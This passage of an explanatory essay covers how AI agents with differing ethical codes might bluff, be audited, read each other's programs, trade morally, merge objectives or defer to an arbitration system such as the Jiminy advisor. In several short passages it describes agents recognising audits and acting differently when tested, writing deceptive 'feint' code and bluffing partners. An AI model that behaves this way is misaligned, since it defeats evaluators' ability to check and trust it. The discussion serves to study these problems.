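Player 1 gets 4 instead of 3 by bluffing an honest partner, and player 2 gets 2 instead of 1.5. Each does better by being honest if the other bluffs. The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one player bluffs, but the players would need a tie-break rule to decide which one bluffs.

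Without such a rule, the players may bluff at random. If player 2 bluffs with probability *q*, player 1 expects 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3 − *q* from honesty and 4(1 − *q*) from bluffing. These are equal when *q* = 1/3. If player 1 bluffs with probability *r*, player 2 expects 1.5 − 0.5*r* from honesty and 2(1 − *r*) from bluffing. These are equal when *r* = 1/3. In this mixed equilibrium, both players bluff with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the talks then fail. The expected payoffs are about 2.67 and 1.33, each a ninth less than if both players had declared honestly.

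Bluffing also makes true claims less believable. Suppose one agent in five is inflexible. In the mixed equilibrium, agents must still claim to be inflexible one time in three overall, so flexible agents bluff one time in six. Only 60 per cent of the claims are then true, and talks fail in one case in nine. If everyone were honest, talks would fail only when two inflexible agents met, which would happen in one case in 25.

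If bluffers could back down after a clash, a bluff would carry no risk. Every flexible agent would then claim to be inflexible, and a partner would learn nothing from the claim.

### Past conduct and audits

An agent that expects to meet the same partner again has more to lose from a lie. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that repeating a game, or linking it to similar games, can make cooperation an equilibrium. In the game of claims, suppose a partner discovers a bluff immediately, and from then on both players use the mixed equilibrium. If Player 1 bluffs, it gains 1 point and loses 1/3 of a point in each later encounter. If Player 2 bluffs, it gains 1/2 a point and loses 1/6 of a point in each later encounter. Both players do better by being honest if they expect more than three further encounters.

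A bluff is hard to detect because, when a partner gives way, a bluffer and a truly inflexible agent behave in exactly the same way. Past conduct is better evidence about promises that an agent has had a chance to break, such as a promise to fetch the nurse. But it provides little evidence about an agent that has just been updated, or one that can start again under a new name.

An auditor can learn more by testing the agent against a simulated partner that never gives way. If the agent eventually yields, its claim was false. Audits can be infrequent if the penalties are large enough. When an auditor tests one claim in ten, a penalty above 10 points would deter player 1 from bluffing against an honest partner, and one above 5 points would deter player 2. But the agent may recognise the test and hold out, and the auditor can't easily check its reasons, because the agent writes its own decision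 traces.

Even a perfect audit would not settle who should give way. If false claims of inflexibility no longer work, a principal can build an agent that really is inflexible, which brings back the game of Chicken between the principals. This is less convenient than lying, though, because a truly inflexible agent can't choose when to be stubborn.

### Dispositions that others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that agents can do well by being honest and cooperative because others can partly see what they are like, a condition he called translucency. In his account, a straightforward maximiser takes every profitable chance to cheat, while a constrained maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate.

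His argument works with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 and its partner 0. Suppose half the population is of each type. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *q*. The expected payoffs are

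constrained: ½(1 + 2*p*) + ½(1 − *q*) = 1 + *p* − *q*/2

straightforward: ½(1 + 3*q*) + ½(1) = 1 + 3*q*/2

The constrained maximisers do better if *p* is more than twice *q*. If only one agent in ten is constrained, *p* must be more than six times *q*, so honest dispositions are harder to sustain when they are rare.

The premise that others can detect a cooperative disposition is more plausible for people than for software. People reveal their dispositions, often unintentionally, through their expressions, their friends and years of small decisions. An AI agent's messages contain only what its training and instructions lead it to produce. If partners reward the signs of a cooperative disposition, developers can train agents to show those signs without having the disposition.

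Direct inspection would avoid this. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) sides with Gauthier and builds "moral robots" that do better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. His players can communicate, test one another's principles and copy them. He distinguishes conditional cooperators, which cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them, from reciprocal cooperators, which cooperate only when the other's cooperation depends on theirs. Reciprocal cooperators therefore exploit partners that cooperate unconditionally, which gives those partners another reason not to reveal their codes.

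Inspection also raises a logical problem. If each player waits to find out what the other will do, neither can start.

### Programs that read each other

Research on program equilibrium offers ways to break this circle. As in the Scheduling Game, principals submit programs that can read each other's source code before they act. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither principal can gain by submitting a different one.

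The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as cooperating only if its opponent's code matches its own byte for byte. Two CliqueBots each get a payoff of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If any other program replaces one of them, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so the replacement gets at most 1.

This cooperation is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. CliqueBot is useless for agents with different ethical codes, because it defects against all of them.

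*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical proof instead of comparing text. For example, a program called DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both would cooperate. The system can therefore prove that the statement is true if it is provable.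 By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable, and both programs find the proof.

Proof-based programs suit agents with different codes better than CliqueBot does, because two such programs can be written differently and follow different principles. Each needs to prove only what the other will do. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists several such designs, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's.

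Even an agent that can read another's program may not be able to predict what it will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that some designs that seem bound to defect against each other cooperate instead, even though each can see the other's procedures in full. Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. CupodBot and DupocBot are each only a few lines long, but how they would act against each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it.

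### What could work with neural networks

These proofs don't carry over to today's language models. A neural network has no short program that states its ethical code, and its behavior comes from a vast number of interacting numerical settings. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, if two networks read each other, at least one would have to take in a network as large as itself. But successful networks are usually far larger than their inputs.

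Alternatively, the network can write a short program that acts in its place. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models understand such code. Models read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 per cent when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Newer models may well do better.

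Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play each other and revise them after reading the opponent's previous version. Agents told to deceive sometimes wrote "feints", programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the reader. These agents didn't do much better than their opponents, but their programs show that readable code can still mislead.

On the ward, the walking robot's maker could put the nurse rule into a small program that locks the robot's wheels at the garden door until a nurse approves the trip. The door robot, or an engineer, could check those few lines without understanding the network. This works for a strict rule about a clearly defined action, provided the program controls the wheels. It would be much harder for a value such as kindness.

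Another option is to reveal less than the whole network. Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. In practice, an agent might get this information by questioning the other agent or knowing its model family. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased cooperation.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues reduce the information to a single number measuring how differently the two agents behave. Each agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold its principal has chosen. In one example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount *d*, the measured difference also rises by *d*, so player 1 defects with probability 2*d* and player 2 with probability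 *d*. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used above, each defection gives the defector 1 more point and takes 3 from its partner. On average, player 1 therefore gains 2*d* and loses 3*d*, so it has no reason to lower its threshold.

They also showed that small neural networks can learn this kind of cooperation in a more complex game. The networks first trained to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, then trained against each other. They reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, and across all 28 they achieved on average about 56 per cent of the possible gain over mutual defection. Without the first stage, cooperation collapsed in all 26 runs.

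Evaluators can measure how similar two language models are by giving them the same test questions. Kundu and colleagues did this with five models on four sets of questions. They also had the models judge how similar they were to a partner after reading its answers and reasoning. The models then played the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing only the resulting similarity score. The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved.

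| Basis of the score | Calculated from their answers | Judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |
| Personality questions | 71% | 63% |
| Decision-theory puzzles | 43% | 55% |
| Very hard exam questions | 2% | 62% |

The scores based on moral choices did slightly better than mediation in earlier tests, but worse than binding contracts. On the exam, the models' answers differed so much that the calculated scores led to almost no cooperation. When the models judged their similarity themselves, however, they decided they were similar and cooperated. An agent's own judgement of similarity therefore also has to be checked by someone else.

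Evaluators can use this method today because it needs only access to each model's answers. It is least useful when two agents have different ethical codes, which is when disclosure matters most, because they will get a low score even if both are completely reliable. An agent could also imitate its partner during the test and act differently afterwards.

### Would a rule against lying help?

Designers might hope to avoid this checking by giving every agent a code that forbids lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where an agent may withhold information but can't lie. Suppose that in the game of claims, an agent's code counts a lie as a loss of *c* points. A fairly weak aversion to lying would then be enough to remove any reason to bluff against an honest partner, since *c* only has to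 be above 1 for player 1 and above 0.5 for player 2.

The partner, however, must know that the aversion is real. Suppose 30 per cent of agents have a code that forbids lying. The other 70 per cent can also declare that theirs does, since they lose nothing by it and their later bluffs would be more convincing. If all of them do so, an agent that hears the declaration should still put the chance that it is true at 30 per cent. The partner therefore needs evidence other than the declaration, such as an auditor's tests of whether the agent lies when it would gain by lying.

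A rule against lying still makes the auditor's work easier. Once the auditor has established that an agent follows this rule, the agent's partners can rely on its other statements without checking each one. If the agent doesn't say it is inflexible, they can also conclude that it is probably flexible, because an honest agent that is inflexible has every reason to say so.

The rule needs to apply to both agents. If player 2 knows that only player 1 is bound by it, player 2 will bluff, and player 1 will get 2 instead of 3. If only player 2 is bound, its payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. A principal may therefore refuse to deploy an honest agent until it has evidence that the other agent is honest too.

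The makers must also agree on what counts as a lie. Many people who would never lie to a friend think it's acceptable to tell a car dealer that they can't pay more when they can. An agent that learned this convention could sincerely declare that it never lies and still falsely claim that it can't concede any more. The test cases for the word "lie" should therefore include claims made while bargaining.

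Finally, an honest agent can still be wrong about itself. The walking robot might sincerely declare that it never leaves a resident alone, even though nobody has tested what it does when it has to fetch a nurse.

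## Settling a difference by bargaining or moral trade

Suppose each robot on the ward now knows the other's ethical code and has good reason to think that information is accurate. They still have to choose a joint plan. In this made-up example, they are considering three plans for the garden on summer evenings, and each plan has a score from 0 to 10 under each code.

| Plan | Door robot's code | Walking robot's code |
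|---|---|---|
| Garden open to everyone | 10 | 0 |
| Garden open to residents who wear location tags | 6 | 7 |
| Garden locked after supper | 0 | 10 |
| No agreement | 2 | 2 |

If the talks fail, the door robot keeps opening the door, the walking robot keeps bringing people back inside, and the evening scores 2 under each code. Neither robot has a reason to accept a plan that scores lower than that under its own code, so the walking robot rejects the open garden and the door robot rejects the locked one, which leaves the tags. The robots can find this plan without comparing their scores, because each can list the plans it prefers to failed talks, and the tags are the only plan on both lists.

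If the door robot's code also had a rule against ever tracking a resident's movements, the robot could not agree to the tags, even though it would still judge them to do as much good as before. The two lists would no longer overlap, so the talks would fail and each robot would get 2 instead of 6 or 7.

The robots might still reach an agreement by tossing a coin between the open garden and the locked one, which is worth 5 to each of them in advance. But the loser would face a plan worth 0, so the robots would need some way to hold the loser to the result. They could also look for a fourth plan, such as an alarm on the garden gate that alerts a nurse when someone leaves the grounds, without tracking anyone. If the alarm were worth 6 under both codes, both robots would prefer it to the coin toss.

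### Trading across moral views

Two agents that bargain over a single question have little to offer each other. If they bargain over several, each can concede on the questions that matter least to it. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines the term as any trade made possible by differences between the parties' moral views.

In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He thinks animals don't matter morally and eats meat mainly because it is convenient. Victoria gives about $100 a year to fight poverty and wouldn't give 1 per cent of her income for that cause alone. They agree that she will give the 1 per cent if he becomes a vegetarian. Paul accepts a small inconvenience so that Victoria will send several hundred dollars a year to the poor,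 and her modest donation roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

The robots could make a similar deal. The next table gives made-up scores for two changes to the ward's routine, compared with leaving it as it is.

| Change | Door robot's code | Walking robot's code |
|---|---|---|
| Garden stays open an hour longer | +8 | −3 |
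| Staff and robots check on every resident hourly at night | −2 | +9 |
| Both changes | +6 | +6 |

Each robot would veto one of the changes if they voted on them separately, but both robots gain from the package.

Moral trade can work even when the parties are on opposite sides of an issue. Ord imagines two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns over a gun control bill. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can make sense even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively. Each would then value the two campaign gifts together at $500 for their own side, so Oxfam is the better choice for anyone who thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign. A door robot that coaxes residents outside and a walking robot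 that talks them out of it are in much the same position, and both could spend the time reading to the residents instead.

Agents with similar codes may have less to trade. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of two people who both care most about worship but follow different gods. Each could probably gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other worshipper. A designer who measures the distance between two codes therefore learns little about how much the agents could gain by bargaining.

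### Trusting the other side of the deal

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust. One of the two kinds of trust he describes is factual trust, which is confidence that the other party is doing what it promised. Victoria can't watch Paul eat every meal, and Paul can't see her bank statements. Ord suggests checking occasionally and ending the deal if either party has cheated, or requiring a deposit that a party loses if it cheats. This problem should be easier for the robots, because the ward can log when the door opens and when someone checks a bedroom.

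A party's ethical code also affects how far others can trust it. Ord points out that someone with a rigid rule against lying and breaking promises makes a good trading partner. But under most forms of consequentialism, an agent should break a deal after receiving the benefits if nobody could enforce the deal and the agent's reputation wouldn't suffer. So if one agent has to act before the other, it may be wise to let the utilitarian agent go first.

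Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the deal. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to give up meat anyway, and Paul himself may not know whether he was. On the ward, if the night checks were going to happen anyway, the walking robot would have given up 3 points for nothing. Contracts don't solve this problem, and longer deals make it worse, because it is harder to predict what someone would have done many years from now. Ord recommends short deals between people who know each other's character.

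Unlike Victoria and Paul, the makers of an AI agent can run a copy of it in the same situation, without offering it a deal, and see what it does. The result is good evidence only if the agent can't recognise the test. Even then, it is weak evidence about an agent that learned in training to hold back until somebody gives it something in return.

### Threats and payment for doing right

An agent that expects payment for stopping something has a reason to start doing it. Ord accepts that a person who sees nothing wrong with meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He compares this incentive with the way insurance makes people less careful, and concedes that the incentive could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. But he doubts that it would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers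 did harm. This reply is less convincing for automated agents, because an agent that judges each offer separately may find every payment worthwhile and keep paying, even though its willingness to pay causes the behavior.

Krauss (2019), in *Moral Market Design*, considers a more aggressive version, in which a meat-eater threatens to buy hundreds of pounds of meat and throw it away unless someone pays him. In a similar real case in 2005, the owner of a rabbit called Toby set up a website threatening to kill and eat him unless people sent $50,000. Krauss replies that courts already punish some otherwise lawful acts done only to cause harm or extract money, such as building a fence to spite a neighbour, and he thinks the law could treat moral extortion the same way. If AI agents from different companies dealt with each other, the companies would need to agree on a similar rule, and to apply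 it they would have to establish why an agent had acted.

Forethought describes a threat as a commitment to make the world worse by the other party's values unless that party makes concessions. Whether or not the victim gives in, it will probably think the world is worse than if the threatener had never existed, which gives a rough way to tell a threat from a trade. Forethought also warns that even if executed threats used only a small share of resources, they could outweigh the gains from trade, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones. More scrupulous agents may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they have to less scrupulous ones. Surrogate goals would limit the damage from some threats but would not prevent all threats.

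Another objection is that people shouldn't need payment to do what they ought to do anyway. The Prindle Institute (2018) raises this point about hush money, which sometimes buys silence that the person already owed. Critics of markets, including the philosopher Michael Sandel, add that payment can crowd out moral motives. Krauss answers both objections by restricting his market to sellers who are morally indifferent to what they give up. An omnivore who sees nothing wrong with meat has no moral motive to crowd out, and paying him to eat vegetables is like paying him to paint a house. Krauss excludes payments to people who think they would be acting wrongly, such as a believer who takes money to change religion.

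That restriction would rule out many of the deals that agents with different codes most need. The walking robot has a moral reason to oppose the extra hour in the garden, so its code scores the hour at −3. Krauss would exclude the robots' package for that reason, but Ord would allow it as long as it broke no absolute rule. Ord's position seems better here, because a nurse who accepts a slightly riskier garden in return for much safer nights hasn't betrayed her principles.

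But the people affected by the deal may object to it. Ord acknowledges that moral trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of those who take part, though he considers it very unlikely that the harm to others would outweigh the benefits if people of all views traded. The residents aren't a party to the robots' deal, however, and the hourly checks would wake them. Unless both codes give the residents' sleep its proper weight, a package worth +6 to each robot could still be bad for the ward.

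### Merging two codes into one objective

Instead of bargaining over every plan, the principals could combine the two codes once and have both robots follow the result. The usual method comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose aggregation theorem recommends a weighted sum of the parties' scores. If the door robot's code has weight *w*, then

merged score = *w* × (door robot's score) + (1 − *w*) × (walking robot's score)

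Without the rule against tracking, the open garden scores 10*w*, the tags score 7 − *w* and the locked garden scores 10 − 10*w*. The tags score highest when *w* is between 1/3 and 7/11 (about 0.64).

The parties still have to bargain over the weight, because the method doesn't determine it. At *w* = 0.7, the merged objective picks the open garden, which the walking robot's code scores at 0, so its maker would do better to refuse the merger and take the 2 points. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, points out that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other entirely is still Pareto-optimal. An acceptable merger therefore has to give each party at least what it would get without an agreement.

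Harsanyi's formula also assumes that the parties agree on the facts. Critch studies what happens when they don't. In his model, two parties build a machine that will observe the world and act for both of them. They have different aims and different beliefs, and they know each other's beliefs. He proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party had assigned to what the machine then observed:

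new weight ∝ old weight × probability the party gave to the observation

In Critch's example, a robot looks at a cake, then divides it between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green.

Suppose the robot starts with a weight of 0.5 each for Alice and Bob. If it sees red, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. The next table compares the robot's options under the old and new weights.

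| Division of the cake | Weights fixed at 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 after seeing red |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 15 | 3 |

With fixed weights, the robot always splits the cake and each person gets 20. With shifting weights, Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Before the robot looks, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to an equal split, and Critch shows that no fixed weighting could do as well for both. The shift in weight settles a bet that both parties wanted to make, rather than rewarding one of them for being right. When the parties share the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to every observation, so the weights never move and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

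In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that works this way and studied how it behaved in a simple environment.

### Should agents bet on their beliefs?

The makers of the two robots could use the same scheme. Suppose the door robot's maker is 90 per cent sure that the first week with an open garden will pass without a near-fall, and the walking robot's maker is 90 per cent sure that it won't. They could agree to use the door robot's code for the next month if the week passes safely, and the walking robot's code if it doesn't. Each maker would then expect its own code to be used.

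They can't both be right. If the true chance of a red cake is *r*, Alice's average payoff from the bet is 30*r* and Bob's is 30(1 − *r*). These add up to 30 whatever *r* is, while an equal split gives them 40 in total. So an observer who values their payoffs equally would advise against the bet, whatever colour the observer expects. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes the same clash in a story about two politicians considering a reform. If the group gives their tastes equal weight, the status quo is better whatever the group believes, but a version of the Pareto principle favours the reform.

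The makers would be betting with the residents' evenings, whereas Alice and Bob bet their own cake. A correct forecast about near-falls doesn't show how much freedom matters compared with safety, and Critch notes that many people regard this kind of mixing of "is" and "ought" as a mistake. His proof also assumes that the parties have already taken account of each other's beliefs and still disagree. Two makers with separate accident records haven't reached that point, so they should pool the records before considering a bet. If they still disagree, there is a good case for keeping the weights fixed and giving up the extra gain each expects.

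### Can the scores be compared?

The scores of 6 and 7 for the location tags come from different codes, so a point may not mean the same in both. A robot can still tell whether it prefers a plan to failure, because it needs only its own scores to do so. Ord's account of moral trade doesn't need a common scale either. An agent whose code only ranks the plans could take part too.

Merging is more demanding because a maker that records its scores on a larger scale can change which plan has the highest total, as in the concert game. The makers could prevent this by fixing the scale first, for example by giving each code's best plan 10 and its worst 0. That scale is a convention, and it favours an agent that hardly cares which plan wins, because it stretches that agent's small preferences to the full range. The makers could instead use a rule such as Nash's, under which the scales don't affect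 the result.

They can't avoid the problem by using rankings alone. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions, which include respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one party dictate the result.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) takes Arrow's theorem as a reason to let agents reach a result by argument instead of by a fixed formula. Two language-model agents negotiated how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. One had an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, drawn from a set of documents. The other had no framework or was told to favour certain demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need. After three rounds, their joint allocation could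 meet standards of fairness that neither agent would have met alone. The agent with the framework moderated a biased partner without fully converting it.

This is encouraging but weak evidence about bargaining between ethical codes. The models were Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which newer models have surpassed. The agents with a framework also didn't follow it consistently, so some of the compromises may have come from agents that weren't following their own codes.

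### Putting a price on a prohibition

Bargaining methods work with scores, and a prohibition is hard to express as a score. The door robot followed its rule against tracking by rejecting the tags before considering their score. But every absolute rule removes options, and two agents with many such rules may have nothing left to agree on. The problem is worse when a rule also forbids any risk of breaking it. A visitor's phone might record where a resident is, so a robot that refuses any chance of tracking could never let visitors in.

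A large penalty is more flexible. If tracking subtracts 100 points under the door robot's code, the tags score 6 − 100 = −94 and the robot still rejects them, while a 1 per cent risk of accidental tracking subtracts only 1 point. But large enough concessions can now outweigh the rule. A walking robot that could offer concessions worth more than 96 points would raise the total above 2 and get its tags. That would be sensible for a rule about office supplies, but the maker presumably doesn't want any concession to outweigh a rule against sedating residents to keep them quiet.

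Limits that look absolute can also turn out to be open to trade-offs. Chaki and colleagues describe a cake problem in which one person, Fran, has a traumatic association with being denied cake and gets no benefit below a minimum slice. They call the minimum a hard constraint and build it into her utility function, which runs from 0 to 1. But a planner that maximises the sum of the utilities could still give Fran less than her minimum if someone else gained more than she lost.

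It also matters who performs the forbidden act. Portmore's *Consequentializing Constraints* defines a moral constraint as a ban on performing a type of act even to prevent two or more other people from each doing something comparable. A penalty of 100 points for every act of tracking, whoever does it, would not create such a constraint, because the door robot would track one resident to stop two other robots from tracking one each, losing 100 points instead of 200. Portmore argues that a ranking of outcomes can accommodate constraints if it is relative to the agent. The door robot's code would then rank its own tracking as far worse than anyone else's.

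This distinction could make the deal possible again. If the rule covers only the door robot's own acts, the walking robot could hand out the tags and monitor them, and the door robot could agree to a plan that scores 6 under its code. Ord makes a similar point about someone who may not lie but may persuade another person to tell the same lie. Some makers would call this a loophole, since the door robot would be helping bring about what its rule forbids. A declaration should therefore specify whether a prohibition covers only the agent's own acts or also plans in which a partner does the forbidden thing, and how much risk of a violation is acceptable.

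### Is the failure point fair?

The tags were acceptable because failure was worth only 2 to each robot. Suppose the door robot has no rule against tracking and announces that it will leave the door open all night if the talks fail. This is no better than the old failure point by the door robot's code, but it scores −5 by the walking robot's. Both robots now prefer even the open garden to failure. Under the Nash rule, with lotteries allowed, they would choose the tags with probability 9/14 and the open garden with probability 5/14. The threat would raise the door robot's expected score from 6 to about 7.4 and lower the walking robot's from 7 to 4.5, without being carried out.

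An agent can also gain by overstating how well it would do without a deal. In Critch's example, Alice does this so that Bob will offer her more weight. Even failure points reported honestly may be unfair, because they reflect who has more power. The robot that controls the only door has a strong position whatever the merits of its code. Forethought makes the same point about bargaining in general, and adds that both power and the fallback can change over time.

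The principals can limit these problems by setting the failure point before the agents start to talk. A reasonable choice is what each robot would have done if it had never met the other, which excludes anything a robot does only to pressure its partner. They could also choose a safe routine that neither robot controls, such as last month's garden hours. Neither choice is neutral. Last month's hours, for example, may have suited one code much better than the other, and the maker of the favored code will then have little reason to compromise.

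Idealised bargaining would not depend on the parties' actual power. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list everyone involved, think of possible solutions, simulate a negotiation between rational parties seeking mutual benefit, and treat the result as the moral answer. On the ward, the simulated parties would include the residents, and nobody could threaten to leave the door open. But each robot would simulate the negotiation itself, and a robot built to prioritise safety may well imagine residents who are happy to stay indoors.

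## Settling a difference by argument, shared rules or human decision

An agent that simulates a negotiation has to guess what the other side would say. If the agents exchange their reasons instead, each can correct the other's wrong guesses, and people can see afterwards why one consideration prevailed. But agents that fully understand each other's reasons may still disagree, and then they need a rule or a person to decide.

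### A council of stakeholders

The Jiminy advisor is a proposed software component that settles moral disputes among the people and institutions with a stake in how a device behaves. Its name refers to Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) introduces the idea with the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The family's norms are to tell the parents and, once they know, not to call the police. The manufacturer doesn't want to report customers unless the law requires it. Under the law, the smoking is illegal and the police should be told.

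This leaves two defensible positions, calling the police and not calling them. To choose between them, the designers rank the values behind each position, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. The result depends on how they compare the two sets of values. If a position wins by having a value at least as important as every value on the other side, calling the police wins, because legality outranks them all. If the designers instead compare the least important value on each side, the positions tie, because health appears on both.

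The later version, described in *The Jiminy Advisor*, does not rank values, because Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) think stakeholders may never agree on a ranking. Each stakeholder supplies norms in advance. A norm may impose an obligation, grant a permission, or establish that one thing counts as another, as a signature counts as a contract. An argument starts from facts and applies norms until it reaches a conclusion.

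One argument attacks another when the designers have listed their conclusions as incompatible. A fact defeats any norm-based conclusion that contradicts it, and a permission defeats an obligation, because permissions express exceptions. Obligations have equal priority, so two of them can defeat each other if the list makes their conflict mutual. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of its members defeats another and the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members. The software finds the largest acceptable sets. If obligations in different sets are incompatible, it has found a moral dilemma.

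It looks for dilemmas at four levels and can stop as soon as it finds none:

1. It examines each stakeholder's norms separately and compares the results.
2. It puts all the stakeholders' arguments together, so that they can defeat one another.
3. It pools the norms themselves, so that one argument can combine norms from different stakeholders.
4. It applies its own rules about whose norms prevail in which circumstances.

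### The speaker that overheard a threat

The main example in *The Jiminy Advisor* is a smart speaker that has recorded evidence of a danger to society, such as a plan that could kill many people. The speaker's norms come from the law, the household and the manufacturer.

| Stakeholder | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The company made the speaker | Comply with the law |
| Law | The company does business in Norway | Comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
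| Household | The speaker collects user data | Protect privacy |
| Household | The data reveal a grave danger | Report it |
| Manufacturer | The data reveal a grave danger | Collect data without permission |
| Manufacturer | The company is registered in Norway | It counts as doing business there |

The designers treat protecting privacy as incompatible with complying with the law and with collecting data without permission. Privacy also defeats reporting, and collecting data without permission defeats legal compliance, but neither holds in reverse. Collecting data without permission and the GDPR conflict in both directions.

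| Level | Acceptable sets of obligations |
|---|---|
| 1. Separate stakeholders | Law: comply with the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data |
| 2. Arguments together | Collect data and report; or protect privacy |
| 3. Norms pooled | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report; or collect data and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| 4. Jiminy's own rules | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

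At level 2, the duty to comply with the law is ruled out. The manufacturer's argument defeats it, and the only argument that could defeat the manufacturer's is the one for privacy, which is incompatible with legal compliance. At level 3, the duty becomes acceptable again, because the manufacturer's norm about registration combines with the law's norm about the GDPR to produce an argument that defeats the manufacturer's and that no stakeholder could have made alone. But there are now three acceptable sets instead of two, so pooling the norms has made the dilemma worse.

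It can also help, as in a variant where Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission not to protect privacy. Level 3 then leaves a single set, under which the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

In the original case, Jiminy has to use its own rules to decide. The law prevails over the manufacturer when a device collects data. It also prevails over the household when there is a grave danger; otherwise the household prevails. Under these rules, the law's argument defeats the argument for privacy, which was the only obstacle to reporting. The norm in favour of reporting came from the household, although by its own norms alone the household would not have reported.

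The same rules give a strange result when the speaker has found no danger. The household prevails over the law, so the speaker should protect privacy and comply with the GDPR, but it no longer has a general duty to comply with the law, because the designers listed that duty as incompatible with privacy. The list of incompatible conclusions therefore matters as much as the norms, and two makers who share a Jiminy would have to agree on both.

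### When the advisor's own rules decide

A rule about which stakeholder prevails gives stakeholders a reason to manipulate the conditions that trigger it. If the law prevails in emergencies, whoever speaks for the law gains by calling everything an emergency. Liao and colleagues guard against this by settling how the situation is classified and which stakeholder prevails before considering any obligations, so a stakeholder can't trigger a preference for itself merely by asserting a disputed classification.

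Sometimes a dilemma remains after level 4. Jiminy can then let the device choose, or pass on the obligations from the largest group of mutually compatible sets it can find. Liao and colleagues don't settle which is better. They assume that someone has supplied Jiminy's rules for the particular field, and don't say where those rules come from. In the speaker case, arguments at the first three levels explained the disagreement, but a tie-break rule ended it.

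How far to go through the levels depends on the application. Liao and colleagues expect higher levels to generally give better recommendations, but each level greatly increases the number of sets to check, so a self-driving car can take the best recommendation it has when time runs out. For sensitive decisions, stakeholders may prefer to stop at the first level without a dilemma, so that nobody is overruled unnecessarily.

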